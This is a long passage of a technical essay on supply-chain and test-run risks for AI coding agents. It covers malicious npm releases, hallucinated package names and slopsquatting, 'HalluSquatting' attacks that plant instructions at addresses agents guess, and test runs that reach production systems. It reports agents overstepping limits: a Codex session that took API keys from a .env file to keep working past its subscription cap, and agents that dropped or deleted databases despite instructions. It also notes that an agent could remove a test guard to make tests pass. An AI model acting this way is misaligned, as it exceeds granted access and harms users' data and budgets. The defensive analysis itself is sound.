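Sometimes an attacker's code can run without an installation. The ChainDrop attackers added settings files to the `keyv` repository. These files ran the attackers' code when someone opened the folder in VS Code or started a Claude Code session there. Marinho points out that this could affect a security engineer who had downloaded the repository to investigate the attack, or an agent sent to look at it.

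Malicious code can also start when a program loads the package, after installation. Corgea (2026) describes fourteen npm packages, disclosed on 21 August, that looked like small tools for handling dates and started their malware on import. Blocking install scripts does not stop them. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) reports a similar case from September, in a package with millions of downloads. Later that month, Antipov's *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* (2026) reported a worm that infected both npm and PyPI, Python's main registry, and also did not start until ordinary code ran.

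Attackers may have been adapting to npm 12, although malware that runs on import predates it. An agent usually installs a package in order to use it, so the delay between install and import may be very short. Its next `npm test` may well load the package and run the code inside.

### Waiting before installing a new release

Another defence is to wait a few days before installing any new release, so that someone has time to notice if it is malicious. Unlike blocking scripts, this works whether the code runs during installation or on import.

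Santos-Grueiro (2026) estimated in *A Difference Without a Distinction* how well waiting to install new releases would have worked against 12 past attacks in which someone used stolen credentials to publish infected versions of existing packages. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day wait 40.

These figures probably make waiting look better than it is, because the sample includes only attacks that were discovered. They also cover only packages that already had users. Waiting a week helps little if nobody notices a malicious package for months. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes a campaign that had published eight malicious packages since August 2023.

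Even if everyone waits before installing new releases, malware can still be discovered, because security companies scan releases automatically. JFrog says all the malicious packages in one 2026 campaign were flagged within 24 hours of publication, and Likhith says StepSecurity's scanner flagged ChainDrop's releases within minutes. Both companies sell this kind of protection, so they have an interest in making these claims, but the short lives of the releases in Santos-Grueiro's sample also suggest that malware is found quickly.

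pnpm has had a one-day wait by default since version 11, released in April 2026. Santos-Grueiro calls this default "loose", because pnpm will still install a newer release if no version that meets the project's requirements is old enough. In current versions, a developer who sets the waiting period explicitly gets a strict one. npm has offered a waiting period since February 2026, but it is off by default.

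Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates automatically, also has a cooldown setting. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular repositories used it. Seven days was the most common setting, but the study didn't test whether that is the best length.

A seven-day wait also delays repairs, so if attackers are already exploiting a flaw in a library, the shop stays exposed for another week. *YUL* (2026), which presents a system that makes coding agents use only the latest versions, cites an earlier finding that systems with outdated dependencies are four times as likely to have security problems. It also quotes a guide for AI coding assistants that recommends telling the agent to "prefer the latest stable release".

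This advice conflicts with waiting. On 4 August 2026, the infected version of `keyv` was the latest release for about 100 minutes, so an agent that followed the guide then would have installed it. The fourfold figure is also weak evidence against a short wait, because it compares outdated systems with current ones and doesn't show that being a week behind does much harm.

A sensible compromise is to delay ordinary updates but not security fixes. Dependabot now does this by default, with a three-day delay for ordinary updates. Tanaka and colleagues also found projects that exempted particular packages, such as cryptographic libraries, from the delay to get fixes quickly.

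Exempting a whole package is risky, though, because the exemption also lets through any later release by an attacker. Santos-Grueiro makes this point about a different pnpm check, which refuses a release if the evidence of its origin is weaker than it was for an earlier release. The check blocked axios 0.30.3, a legitimate release. Developers who responded by exempting all of axios would also have let in the attacker's release, 0.30.4. Santos-Grueiro recommends exempting only the exact version that someone has reviewed. An agent that needs an urgent fix could likewise exempt only a reviewed version from a waiting period.

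## What happens when the package name was made up by the model?

The attackers behind ChainDrop had to break into packages that people already used. An agent can spare an attacker that work by trying to install a package whose name the model made up. `npm install` fails harmlessly with a "not found" error unless somebody has published a package under that name. In that case, npm installs whatever that person uploaded, and the agent sees an ordinary successful installation.

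A hallucinated package name is a name that a model produces for a package that doesn't exist. Slopsquatting means registering such a name so that anyone who installs it gets the registrant's code. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation suggested the word, which dates from April 2025. Nesbitt (2025), in *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion*, recalls talking with Larson about how someone could use a registry's logs of failed requests to see which nonexistent packages people try to install, and so which names would be worth registering.

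### Where the names come from

A model writes a package name the way it writes any other text, one short piece at a time, choosing pieces that are likely to follow what came before. For a popular package, the most likely result is the real name, because it appears so often in the training data. For an unusual task, the model may have no real name to recall, but it can make one up by imitating the thousands it has seen. Park's *Slopsquatting*, a study by the security company Trend Micro, gives the example of `opentelemetry-instrumentation-`, a common prefix for Python packages. In one test, Claude Code added the name of a web framework to this prefix and listed the result as a requirement, although Python's registry, PyPI, had no such package.

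Models can also get package names wrong because of the code they learn from. Python programs that use the image library OpenCV contain the line `import cv2`, but the package is named `opencv-python`. A model that relies on the import line will tell pip to install `cv2` instead.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2024) examined 76,489 hallucinated Python package names. Of these, 8.7% were real JavaScript packages, so the models sometimes gave a real name for the wrong language. Only 0.17% were packages that had been removed from PyPI, so outdated training data explains very little. Most of the names were not misspellings either, since only 13.4% were within two edits (letters added, removed or changed) of a real package name and almost half were at least six edits away.

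In *What is Slopsquatting?*, Durnas reports from the same research that 38% of hallucinated names are blends of two real ones. This seems to be a misreading, because the researchers measured only spelling distance and found that 37.9% of names were three to five edits from the nearest real package. Some names are certainly blends, but nobody seems to have counted them.

An attacker needs names that recur, since a name that a model produces only once will never reach a victim. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced a hallucinated name and ran each one ten more times. The same name reappeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. Presumably some of the names were highly probable outputs for their prompts, while others were improbable ones that happened to be sampled. Of the distinct names, 81% came from only one of the 16 models tested, so registering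 a single name would usually reach only that model's users.

### How often models do this

Spracklen and colleagues presented the first large measurement of made-up package names at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They gave 16 models questions from Stack Overflow and tasks that a model had written from the descriptions of popular packages, and the models produced 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. The researchers collected the packages named in install commands, asked each model which packages its code needed, and compared all the names with lists taken from the registries in January 2024.

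The models named 2.23 million packages, and 19.7% of them did not exist. The rate averaged 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%.

Some older measurements of package hallucination may be too high. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* that Python's built-in modules, such as `json`, appear in no registry, so a simple registry check counts them as hallucinations. In their own tests of eight small models, this raised the Python hallucination rate by as much as 9.4 percentage points.

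In April 2026, Churilov put the same prompts to five models newer than the 2024 ones and collected 199,840 responses (*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, 2026). The paper's fourth version, from November, replaces all the numbers in the first three, which relied on old package lists and counted correct lines like `import cv2` as hallucinations. For the new version, Churilov checked every candidate name against the live registries, using two methods on two days, and used the packages' creation dates to work out whether each one had existed when the model named it. These corrections lowered every model's hallucination rate by about a fifth.

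| Model | Hallucinated share of package mentions | Responses with at least one hallucinated name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini comes last in one column and first in the other mainly because it refused or gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. Churilov ran it at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, so it may do better in normal use.

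DeepSeek's model, the only open one of the five, is no longer far behind the others. But the best rate in 2026 is practically the same as GPT-4 Turbo's in 2024, so the top models improved little on this measure in two years. The comparison is a bit loose despite the shared prompts, because Churilov took names only from install commands and import lines and did not ask the models for lists. The rate was higher for JavaScript in 2024 but higher for Python with every model in 2026.

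All five models invented the same 104 names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These are the most worrying, because an attacker who registered just one could target users of any of the five models. Churilov suggests that the models learned the names from the same tutorials or applied the same naming conventions too broadly. For example, the web framework Ember has modules with names like `@ember/service` that look like npm packages but come inside Ember's main package. Nobody can exploit those names, since only Ember's developers can publish under `@ember`. The registries also block some of the other names.

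### Does anyone register the names?

Churilov shared the list of common names privately with PyPI's security team and the security company Socket. The list went public by mistake the next day, 30 April 2026, and stayed public until 7 November. The exposure made it possible to test whether publishing hallucinated names attracts squatters.

The data don't show that publishing the list of hallucinated names led anyone to register them. About six months later, 25 of all 2,282 hallucinated names (roughly 1%) had been registered, including one of the 104 on the list and 24 of the 2,178 others. Churilov's main comparison, planned before he checked the registries, matched published names with unpublished ones of similar length and frequency. None of the 87 published names had been registered, compared with two of the 101 unpublished ones. Because the groups were so small, the test would probably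 have missed any increase smaller than one from 1% to about 10%.

The 1% is not an attack rate. Of the 25 packages, npm removed one for malware, one was empty, and another was a placeholder whose publisher said it was reserving the name. Churilov didn't inspect the other 22, and some of them may be harmless, since researchers and defenders register names too.

The models suggested at least 23 names that had already hosted malware. npm had replaced 13 of those packages with placeholders, and the other ten were gone from PyPI. The models may have learned some of these names from the malicious packages' own pages or from news about them, so this doesn't prove that attackers picked the names because models suggest them. Either way, a name can be dangerous even if it was registered long before anyone tested the model.

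Durnas describes a possible case of slopsquatting. A developer who wants the real package `eslint-plugin-unused-imports` could get a suggestion to install `unused-imports`, which was malware. It still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026. Durnas, whose employer Aikido sells protection against such packages, says the company can't prove what the attacker intended.

### What changes when an agent does the installing

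Churilov tested models that answered once, without tools, and explicitly excluded agents that can search a registry. An agent that looks up a name before using it might avoid most of these mistakes. It also sees the "not found" error and can correct itself. But it may run the install command before anyone has read the name. The study also excludes small models, and its prompts have been public since January 2025, so they may be in the newer models' training data. No comparable measurement seems to exist for agents that use the strongest models of late 2026.

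In an early test in 2025, Park looked at how often the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor make up package names. Eleven models first wrote code for 100 tasks without an agent's tools, and Park then gave the agents the ten tasks that had produced the most made-up names. The agents made up roughly half as many names as the models had. Cursor, which had extra tools for searching the web and reading current documentation, did best but still made mistakes.

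Ten tasks is a very small sample, and the tasks were flawed. A model had written them, with instructions to require the newest libraries, and several called for libraries that don't exist. One task named five libraries and gave a release date for each. Codex listed all five as requirements, though four were missing from PyPI. Codex failed to check the names, but it didn't invent them. A real user could make the same kind of request after reading another model's advice.

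Larger tests of agents have looked at skills instead of packages. A skill is a file of instructions for doing a task, sometimes with scripts, and anyone can publish one in a public registry. In *Skills That Don't Exist*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked 12 set-ups, eight of them agents, to recommend skills for 15,000 requests. On average, 36.9% of the distinct names the agents gave did not exist anywhere the researchers looked, almost the same as the 36.0% for models used without an agent.

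These rates don't apply to packages. Skills are so new that most of the models had never seen one in training, and many of the requests came from forum posts for which no suitable skill existed. But the agents did have web search and were instructed to leave the answer empty if they couldn't verify a name. Yuan and colleagues explain that searching didn't help much because a search for `visual-studio-code`, for example, finds plenty of pages about the well-known editor, but none that show a skill of that name exists. The same could easily happen with packages, so an agent should query the registry instead of the web.

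In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would act on what they found under an invented name. A user typically asks for a code repository by its short name, and the agent has to supply the owner's name to complete the address. The researchers worked out which wrong addresses and skill names models produced most often for popular projects and put their own instructions there, a technique they call HalluSquatting.

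In 20 trials with each set-up, coding assistants fetched the researchers' repository 7 to 20 times, and the instructions inside took effect in 20% to 65% of all trials. For skills, in ten trials with each set-up, the assistants made 8 to 10 fetches and the attack succeeded in 40% to 100% of trials. The researchers chose targets that models get wrong, mostly projects too recent for the models to know, so these figures measure what a careful attacker could achieve, not how often an ordinary request goes wrong.

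### The react-codeshift case

At least one made-up package name, `react-codeshift`, has spread among real projects. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen describes finding it repeatedly while searching GitHub for `npx` commands that named unpublished packages. The name looks like a blend of `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`, two real tools for rewriting code automatically.

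Eriksen traced the name to a single change to a public repository on 17 October 2025, which added 47 skills written by a model, apparently without review. At least two included an instruction to run `npx react-codeshift`. Other people then copied the repository. About a hundred of the copies kept the file in the same place, one user put it into more than 30 repositories, and somebody translated it into Japanese. By the time Eriksen registered the name, on 14 January 2026, it appeared in 237 repositories, none of them a major project.

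Eriksen published a harmless package under the name. It had about 74 downloads on the first day and then between one and four a day. Any new package gets 60 to 100 downloads from security scanners and mirror sites, and then normally none, so Eriksen concludes that the later downloads came from agents obeying the skills. That is plausible, but download counts can't distinguish agents from other sources, such as people trying out the command, and the published figures cover only five days after the first.

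Nobody was harmed and the numbers are tiny, but the case matters because of how the name spread. The models in Churilov's test had to invent a name afresh each time, whereas here one model made the mistake once and every later agent read it in what looked like documentation. Those later agents weren't hallucinating, so a better model wouldn't necessarily avoid the error. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) shows that attackers can also do this on purpose, using a malicious skill to steer an agent towards invented packages.

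People also make this mistake without AI. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen reports registering 128 unclaimed names that appeared in npm packages or their instructions. Those names received 121,539 downloads in seven months, including 48,356 for `openapi-generator-cli`, the most popular. The tool exists, but its package is `@openapitools/openapi-generator-cli`, so anyone who left out `@openapitools/` got whatever was registered under the shorter name. `react-codeshift` had negligible traffic by comparison.

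`npx` normally asks before it fetches a package, but Eriksen points out that the confirmation prompt shows only the name and version, not who published the package or when. An agent with permission to proceed will answer yes. npm 12's block on install scripts doesn't help, because `npx` runs the package itself. `--no-install` is safer because it makes `npx` use only what is already on the machine and fail otherwise.

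### Which checks catch a squatted name

Checking whether a package exists in the registry does not protect against a made-up name that an attacker has already registered. Spracklen and colleagues reject simple filtering against a list of all packages for this reason, since an attacker can get a name onto the list just by publishing a package under it. If nobody has registered the name, the check catches it, but so would the failed installation. The check is still worth running on code that nobody will install straight away, because it finds the bad name before an attacker registers it.

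*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) adds a second stage, a classifier that judges a package by its name and its details on PyPI. With both stages, locally run models produced code free of hallucinated names in 76% of runs. The hallucination rate was at most 10% for routine tasks and between 40% and 73% for prompts designed to provoke hallucinations. None of these figures measures how often the classifier would recognize a real squatted package, which is the purpose of the second stage.

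A package's age is probably the most useful single clue that a model made up its name. If an agent proposes a package from memory, but the package first appeared in the registry after the model's training data ends, the model can't have learned about it, so the name must have been a guess that happens to match a real package. For made-up names, this is a better test than a waiting period of a few days. It still misses a name that an attacker registered years ago, and it wrongly flags a new package that the agent has just read about in reliable documentation.

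Download counts can mislead, because a squatted package name that models recommend often will look popular. Durnas reports that in early 2024 the researcher Bar Lanyado noticed models repeatedly recommending a nonexistent Python package called `huggingface-cli`, and uploaded an empty one under that name. It was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months, and the Chinese company Alibaba had copied the faulty install command into the instructions for one of its projects. Durnas recommends checking who published a package and when, which would at least have shown that Lanyado's package had no connection to the company Hugging Face.

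An agent that may install only what the project's lockfile lists can't introduce a made-up package name. But if the agent is allowed to add packages, the lockfile will record a package that a squatter has registered under a made-up name like any other, and colleagues will then install it too. New packages therefore have to be checked before anyone saves the new lockfile to the shared repository.

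A list of approved packages is stricter. Spracklen and colleagues call this approach "blunt and reactive" because someone has to keep the list up to date. For coding agents, maintaining it may be less work than it sounds. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 code changes proposed by agents and found that only 1.3% added a new dependency. If a person had to approve each new dependency, the agents would have stopped to ask for about one change in 77. The figure leaves out one-off `npx` commands and packages that an agent tried and then dropped, so the actual number of requests would be higher.

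### Stopping the model from writing the name

A developer can also try to make the model invent fewer package names, rather than only checking them afterwards. One way is retrieval, which looks up suitable real packages and adds them to the prompt. Spracklen and colleagues found that this cut the rate of invented names from 26.3% to 13.4% for CodeLlama, but only from 16.1% to 12.2% for DeepSeek. Further training on correct examples lowered DeepSeek's rate to 2.7%, but the share of standard programming problems it solved fell from 51% to 25%. Djire and colleagues tried retrieval with eight small models in four languages and found that it helped in only 18 of the 32 model-language combinations.

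By one measure, retrieval worked much better for skills, where Yuan and colleagues report that it cut the rate from 40.8% to 3.2%. But even the best-defended system named the right skill only about one time in six, so much of its safety came from not answering. Not answering is a good outcome for an agent that can ask its user.

Constrained generation goes further and makes it impossible for the model to write a name that isn't on a given list. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PackMonitor*, do this for Python. Their program watches the model's output and does nothing until the model begins a `pip install` command. From then on it works like this:

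1. The model gives every possible next piece of text *v* a score, ℓ(*v*), as usual.
2. PackMonitor adds each piece to the name written so far and checks whether any package on the list begins that way.
3. If none does, it changes the score to −∞. A piece's probability is proportional to *e* raised to its score, so the probability becomes exactly zero.
4. The model chooses among the remaining pieces, and it can end the name only where a complete name on the list ends.

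With a list of 706,618 PyPI packages, the hallucination rate fell from between 3.3% and 8.4% to zero for all five models tested. Responses took 7% to 28% longer, and the models scored as well as before on a standard programming test. The method rules out any other rate by design, but the result shows that it works at the size of a real registry.

A name on the list can still be the wrong one. Suppose a model is about to write `google-protobuf`, which the researchers give as a typical hallucination for the Python package `protobuf`. PackMonitor blocks the name at some point after `google-`, and the model must then finish with a real package name that starts the same way. The researchers showed that the models still recommended about as many packages as before, but not that these were the packages users needed. The model might therefore quietly install an irrelevant package, when the made-up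 name would have caused an error that someone could notice.

Like an existence check, PackMonitor can't stop a hallucinated name that an attacker registered before someone downloaded the list, because the name is then on the list and the model can write it. A list of approved packages would fix this, but then it would be simpler to have the package manager refuse any package not on it, which also covers names that the agent copied from a skill. The researchers tested only `pip install` commands in chat answers from models with about seven or eight billion parameters. The method also requires control over how the model picks its words, which customers of a hosted model normally don't have.

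How an agent reacts to a "not found" error may matter as much as any of these tools. Suppose the agent working on the web shop tries to install a package for discount codes and npm can't find it. If the agent then tries similar names until one installs, that package may be a stranger's malware. It should instead treat the error as a sign that it doesn't know the name, look for the package in the documentation of the tool it belongs to, and ask the developer if it isn't there.

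## What can running the tests change outside the project?

With its packages installed, the agent in the web shop example runs `npm test`. A test is a short program that runs part of the shop's code and checks the result. Many tests are harmless. One that checks that a 10% discount on $50 comes to $5 only does arithmetic, so it fits the sample instructions that call running tests a reversible action. An end-to-end test, however, uses the shop as a customer would, by signing up, placing an order and paying. In response, the shop writes to a database, creates a record with a payment company, sends a welcome e-mail and perhaps stores an invoice in a cloud account. Whether any of this reaches real systems depends on the addresses and keys that the test run picked up.

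### What happens during a test run

If the shop has end-to-end tests, `npm test` typically works like this:

1. npm finds the `test` script in `package.json` and runs it. If the file also has a `pretest` script, npm runs that first, although nobody typed its name.
2. The test program loads its configuration, including the database's address and the keys for the payment, mail and cloud services. This changes nothing yet, but every later step acts on whichever systems these values point to.
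3. Set-up code creates a known starting state. It usually empties or rebuilds the database's tables and adds a few invented customers.
4. The tests run. Each invented sign-up can create a record in the payment account and send an e-mail.
5. Clean-up code removes what the tests left behind. It may delete rows, drop tables or delete files from cloud storage.

### Why tests empty tables

Suppose a test places an order and checks that the `orders` table has exactly one row. If yesterday's run left an order behind, the test fails even though the code is fine. *Database Testing*, in the manual for the popular PHP web framework Laravel, therefore recommends resetting the database after each test and describes a component, `RefreshDatabase`, that does this. *How I destroyed the staging database* (Deleu, 2017) explains that this component drops all tables before the first test, then runs the tests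 inside transactions, which are quicker to undo.

It is sensible for set-up code to empty a throwaway database, but the inherited credentials determine which database it empties, as with the colleague whose `.env` file still listed production. Even a trivial test can trigger this. In *Whole database empty after running php artisan test*, markusva describes running a single practice test that checked only that there were no purchase orders. The run emptied every table before making that check.

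How much a mistaken test run destroys depends partly on how narrowly the set-up and clean-up code is written. In *Oops I ran the tests on prod*, Vashisht (2026) recalls running the test suite of Quartz, a task scheduler, while connected to production between 2017 and 2020. Vashisht asked around and found that everything still worked. The tests dropped only Quartz's tables, whose names all start with `qrtz_`, and the company kept its business data in a separate database. Vashisht doesn't say what happened to the scheduled tasks.

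### How a test run gets the wrong address

Most frameworks let developers choose separate settings for tests, but these don't always take effect, sometimes because they replace only some of the ordinary ones. According to its documentation, Bun reads `.env` and then, during tests, `.env.test`, whose values take precedence. If the shop's `.env.test` has a test database address but no payment key, the tests will use the test database and the live payment account.

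Bun also skips `.env.local` during tests. If a developer keeps production values in `.env` and overrides them with safe ones in `.env.local`, the shop uses the safe values when run by hand, but its tests use the production ones. If a Laravel project has a `.env.testing` file, Laravel reads it instead of `.env`, so a value missing from `.env.testing` isn't filled in from `.env`.

In Laravel, running the tests can erase the real database if the application's settings have been cached. Developers usually put their test settings in `phpunit.xml`, which might specify a temporary database in the computer's memory. But the command `php artisan config:cache`, which makes the application start faster, saves the final value of every setting in one file, and Laravel then uses that file and ignores the settings in `phpunit.xml`. In *Cached config causes tests to overwrite live data*, a user reported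 that the tests passed and left the real database alone without the saved file, but when they ran the same tests with it, the tests failed and all the previous data was gone. Laravel's *Testing* tells developers to clear the saved settings before running tests.

Deleu made this mistake with a staging database that the whole team shared. Deleu had connected to staging to measure the speed of a new feature and saved the settings, so the next test run dropped every table. Restoring a snapshot from five minutes earlier took Deleu 15 to 20 minutes.

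Developers have also run into other causes:

- A bug report by dillingham says that Herd, a program for running PHP on a developer's own computer, set the environment's name to `local` and so overrode the `testing` in `phpunit.xml`.
- oleynikd, in *Testing environment is not loaded inside a docker container*, got `testing` when running the tests directly on a computer but `local` when running them in a container on it.
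- Dave, in *"rake test" wipes my development database*, lost the data in a development database under an old version of the framework Rails, although the configuration file listed a separate database for tests.

In most of these cases the developer had set up a separate test database, so an agent that read `phpunit.xml` before running the tests would have found a harmless database there and reasonably concluded that the run was safe. A more reliable check is to start the program in test mode, without any set-up code, and print the name of the database it is connected to.

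### The Stripe case

Records that a test run adds to a live service can go unnoticed for much longer than an emptied database. In *We Leaked 1,368 Customers into Our LIVE Stripe Account via E2E Tests*, Romain describes how this happened at Access Proof, which checks websites for accessibility.

The company ran end-to-end tests automatically after every change to its main code. Each run signed up about 30 fake users, and for each one the application created a customer record at Stripe, a payment company, and sent a welcome e-mail. The tests should have used Stripe's test key, which only reaches separate practice data. But someone had put the live key in the automated test environment while debugging a couple of months earlier and never changed it back. The tests were six weeks old, so the key was probably wrong from the first run. In the Wisp case, a debugging session had likewise left the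 production address in the `.env` file that the agent used.

In those six weeks the tests added 1,368 customers to the live account, which had about 80 real sign-ups. At 30 per run, that is about 46 runs, or roughly one a day. Presumably the tests kept passing, because creating a customer works the same way with either key.

Nobody received an alert. Stripe doesn't charge for customer records and didn't flag the obviously fake addresses. The company's own notifications covered invoices and subscriptions, which the tests hadn't created. Someone eventually opened the customer list while debugging something else and noticed that it was far too long.

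Romain removed the records with a script that deleted every customer in the live account whose e-mail address matched certain patterns for test addresses. The script took about 12 minutes and saved a list of the deleted records. This clean-up may have been riskier than the original mistake. One pattern matched any address with `+test` before the @ sign, at any domain, so the script would also have deleted a real customer with such an address. Deleting a Stripe customer is permanent and cancels any active subscriptions. An agent asked to do the same clean-up should first list the matches and let a person check them.

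Romain warns that mailing lists, analytics, search indexes, sales databases and cloud storage can fill up in the same way. An employee using the sales database might then try to contact a customer who doesn't exist.

### When test messages reach real people

The Stripe records were in the company's own account, so the company could delete them. A sent e-mail can't be taken back. On 17 June 2021, according to Inside Edition's *HBO Max Subscribers Were Perplexed After They Received a Strange Email*, subscribers to the streaming service HBO Max received a message with the subject "Integration Test Email #1". Its only text said that integration tests used the template. (An integration test checks whether several parts of a system work together.)

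Next TV's *HBO Max Sends Test Email to Some Subs, Blames Intern* (2021) reports that HBO Max apologized on Twitter for sending a test email to part of its mailing list and blamed an intern. The apology didn't explain the error, but presumably a test used the real mailing list or a copy of it. The email was empty, so people mostly joked about it. If the web shop's tests told real customers that their orders had been cancelled, the shop would have to write to all of them again, and some might already have bought the goods elsewhere.

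### Cases that involved an agent

Of the accounts above, only Wisp's mentions an agent. Deleu's accident and the HBO Max e-mail happened before today's coding agents existed. Most of the agent cases are less well documented.

In the closest example, Claude loaded a `.env` file with a production database's address and ran tests that wiped the database, according to a single sentence in cc-safe-setup's *prevent database wipe*, a page about a safety add-on for Claude Code. The page cites a numbered bug report but doesn't include the date or whether anyone recovered the data. The add-on blocks commands such as `php artisan migrate:fresh`, which drops and recreates all tables. It would probably miss a test command whose set-up code does the same thing, which may be how the database was wiped in this example.

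platy, in *.env file automatically loaded into bash environment for tool calls*, explains better how an agent's test run can differ from a person's. In version 2.0.55, platy reports, Claude Code loaded the project's `.env` file into the environment of every command it ran. Integration tests therefore connected to different systems than when platy ran them by hand. Claude didn't seem to know about this behaviour and suggested that platy's own shell configuration was responsible. The report mentions no lost data, but the same thing could easily mislead a reviewer. A developer who has run `npm test` safely for months has good reason to approve it, but the agent's run may use other settings.

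Other agents did damage while doing work related to tests. In *Dropping my local db, even with instructions to avoid destructive operations*, a user of the coding tool Cursor reports that an agent working on a smoke test (a quick check of the main features) ran `meteor reset` and deleted the merchant records in a local database. AI Productivity's *Developer's AI Agent Deletes 25,000 Documents From the Wrong Database* retells the story of an agent that was supposed to clean up test data. Agarwal, in *Claude Code's memory is theater*, describes an agent whose work led to 36 calls to a production address in 15 minutes, each of which e-mailed a real customer. This account is also second-hand, and it isn't clear that the calls were part of a test.

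The most detailed case of an agent using inherited credentials comes from *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (dev112, 2026), and it didn't involve tests. dev112 had told ten Codex sessions to keep working until they had analysed a large set of images and videos. When one session reached the limit of its ChatGPT subscription, it wrote scripts that took OpenAI and Google keys from the application's `.env` file and paid for further model use with them. OpenAI's records show 1,917 requests in one day, costing about $453. dev112 had forbidden the agent to use ChatGPT's website but hadn't thought to mention paid keys.

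Codex's request log contained none of these calls, because separate Python programs had made them. dev112 found the charges on the billing page. A $600 monthly spending limit didn't stop them, and the bill for July came to $812.47. Tests also run as separate programs, so an agent's log can also miss calls made by `npm test`.

In *What to Put in Your AGENTS.md*, a post on Prisma's blog, Sundarani (2026) says that agents will generally run experiments on whatever database they find in `.env`, and that the whole team often shares that database. The post gives no figures, and Prisma sells databases for agents to use instead. But the claim is plausible, since most developers would also run the tests with the project's existing settings.

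### Build scripts, seed scripts and development servers

Other routine commands load the same settings. A seed script fills a database with sample data, and many seed scripts empty the tables first so that a second run doesn't create duplicates. If `.env` contains the production database's address, `npm run seed` may replace the shop's customer records with sample data. Prisma's *Stop your AI agent dropping your database* mentions an agent that dropped 87 tables because `.env` pointed at production. The user had only asked it to change one field.

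A development server runs the shop on the developer's own computer so that the developer can try it out. Starting the server may also start the shop's background jobs. With production settings, these jobs could send queued e-mails or charge customers for renewals, even if nobody opens the site.

Build scripts mostly write local files, but those files can contain secrets. GeoffWilliams (2024) reported in *bun build --target=bun inlines environment variable and .env file values* that Bun had copied values from `.env` into the program it built. If a developer publishes a program with a live key inside, rebuilding it without the key won't undo the disclosure.

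### Which defences work, and where they fail

A mock stands in for a service and returns prepared answers, so a test that mocks Stripe never contacts Stripe. However, mocks cover only the calls someone thought to replace. The shop's sign-up test may mock the payment and still send a real welcome e-mail. Tests that use mocks also miss problems that only the real service would show. eve.gd's *claude code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* (2026) gives this as one reason developers keep live keys on their own computers. Another is that some services have no test mode.

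Throwaway databases are more realistic. Sundarani recommends having the agent create a new one for each task with a Prisma command, which provides a real PostgreSQL database that deletes itself after 72 hours. Emptying it does no harm. But because it starts out empty, it can't reveal errors that depend on existing data, such as a new mandatory column that old rows have no value for. The Stripe key in the same `.env` file also remains available, and a program with saved settings may ignore the new database's address.

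Something similar is now possible for cloud services. In November 2026, Willison (2026) welcomed an official Amazon Web Services (AWS) emulator that imitates many AWS services on the developer's computer, without a paid key. Developers still have to configure the tests to use it. Without that setting, the tests will presumably contact the real services with whatever credentials they have inherited.

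Test-only accounts let the tests use a real service without touching real customers. Stripe's *Can AI agents build real Stripe integrations?* describes a benchmark in which agents received test keys and graders could check the objects the agents created. Access Proof also meant to use a test key, but the plan failed because of one forgotten setting. Vashisht describes a more reliable version for databases, in which the tests log in as a user who doesn't exist in production. If only the database address is wrong, the login fails and the tests change nothing. But if the tests load a complete production `.env`, they also get a working username and password.

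Vashisht prefers to write the test database's address directly into the tests, so that no `.env` file can change it. This goes against the usual advice to keep configuration out of the code, and it doesn't work when several copies of the tests need different databases at the same time.

A start-up guard stops a program from running if its settings look dangerous. After the Stripe incident, Romain added one that stops the application if its Stripe key begins with `sk_live_` and the variable `CI` is `true`, as it is on most automated test services. This guard would have caught the error on the first run, but `CI` usually isn't set on a developer's laptop, where an agent is likely to run the tests. The guard also misses live keys with restricted permissions, which begin with `rk_live_`.

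Romain also changed the sign-up code to skip Stripe for e-mail addresses that look like test addresses, so the tests no longer check whether creating a Stripe customer works. A real user with a matching address also gets no Stripe record.

Deleu's guard is better because it lists allowed settings instead of forbidden ones. It runs just before the database set-up and stops the tests if the settings differ from those expected, so it also catches mistakes nobody predicted. Deleu also recommends a database user without permission to drop tables, though such a user may still be able to delete every row. Even a good guard protects only the services it checks. It is also ordinary code in the project, so an agent trying to get the tests to pass could remove it.

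Some projects need to test live services and put those tests behind a separate command. *Testing*, a page in the documentation for the open-source AI assistant OpenClaw, describes tests that run only with `pnpm test:live` or when a particular variable is set. Its phone call test places no call unless the user adds `--yes`. Requiring a separate command or flag makes it much clearer to a reviewer what the agent is about to do. But if someone leaves the variable set after a debugging session, an ordinary test command can run live tests. By default, OpenClaw's live tests take any keys they need from the environment, so whoever runs them may not know which account will be charged.

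The developer can also keep live credentials away from the agent. Bernstein's *env isolation* describes how Bernstein, a program that runs coding agents, passes them only the environment variables on an approved list. A user can check this by setting a fake secret, having the agent print its environment and confirming that the secret is missing. Claude Code's settings can't remove a variable, but Anthropic notes that they can set it to an empty value, which the commands Claude Code runs then inherit. Neither method helps if the test program reads the key from a `.env` file, so the developer also has to remove the live key from that file.

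## Which deletions and Git commands cannot be undone?

Only the last of the four commands in the web shop example, `rm -rf build`, is obviously a deletion. Developers often let agents delete and overwrite files freely because the project is in Git, a program that records earlier versions of files. Git makes many mistakes easy to undo, but it can only restore content that someone has saved in it, and several of its own commands destroy work that no one has saved there.

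### What Git stores

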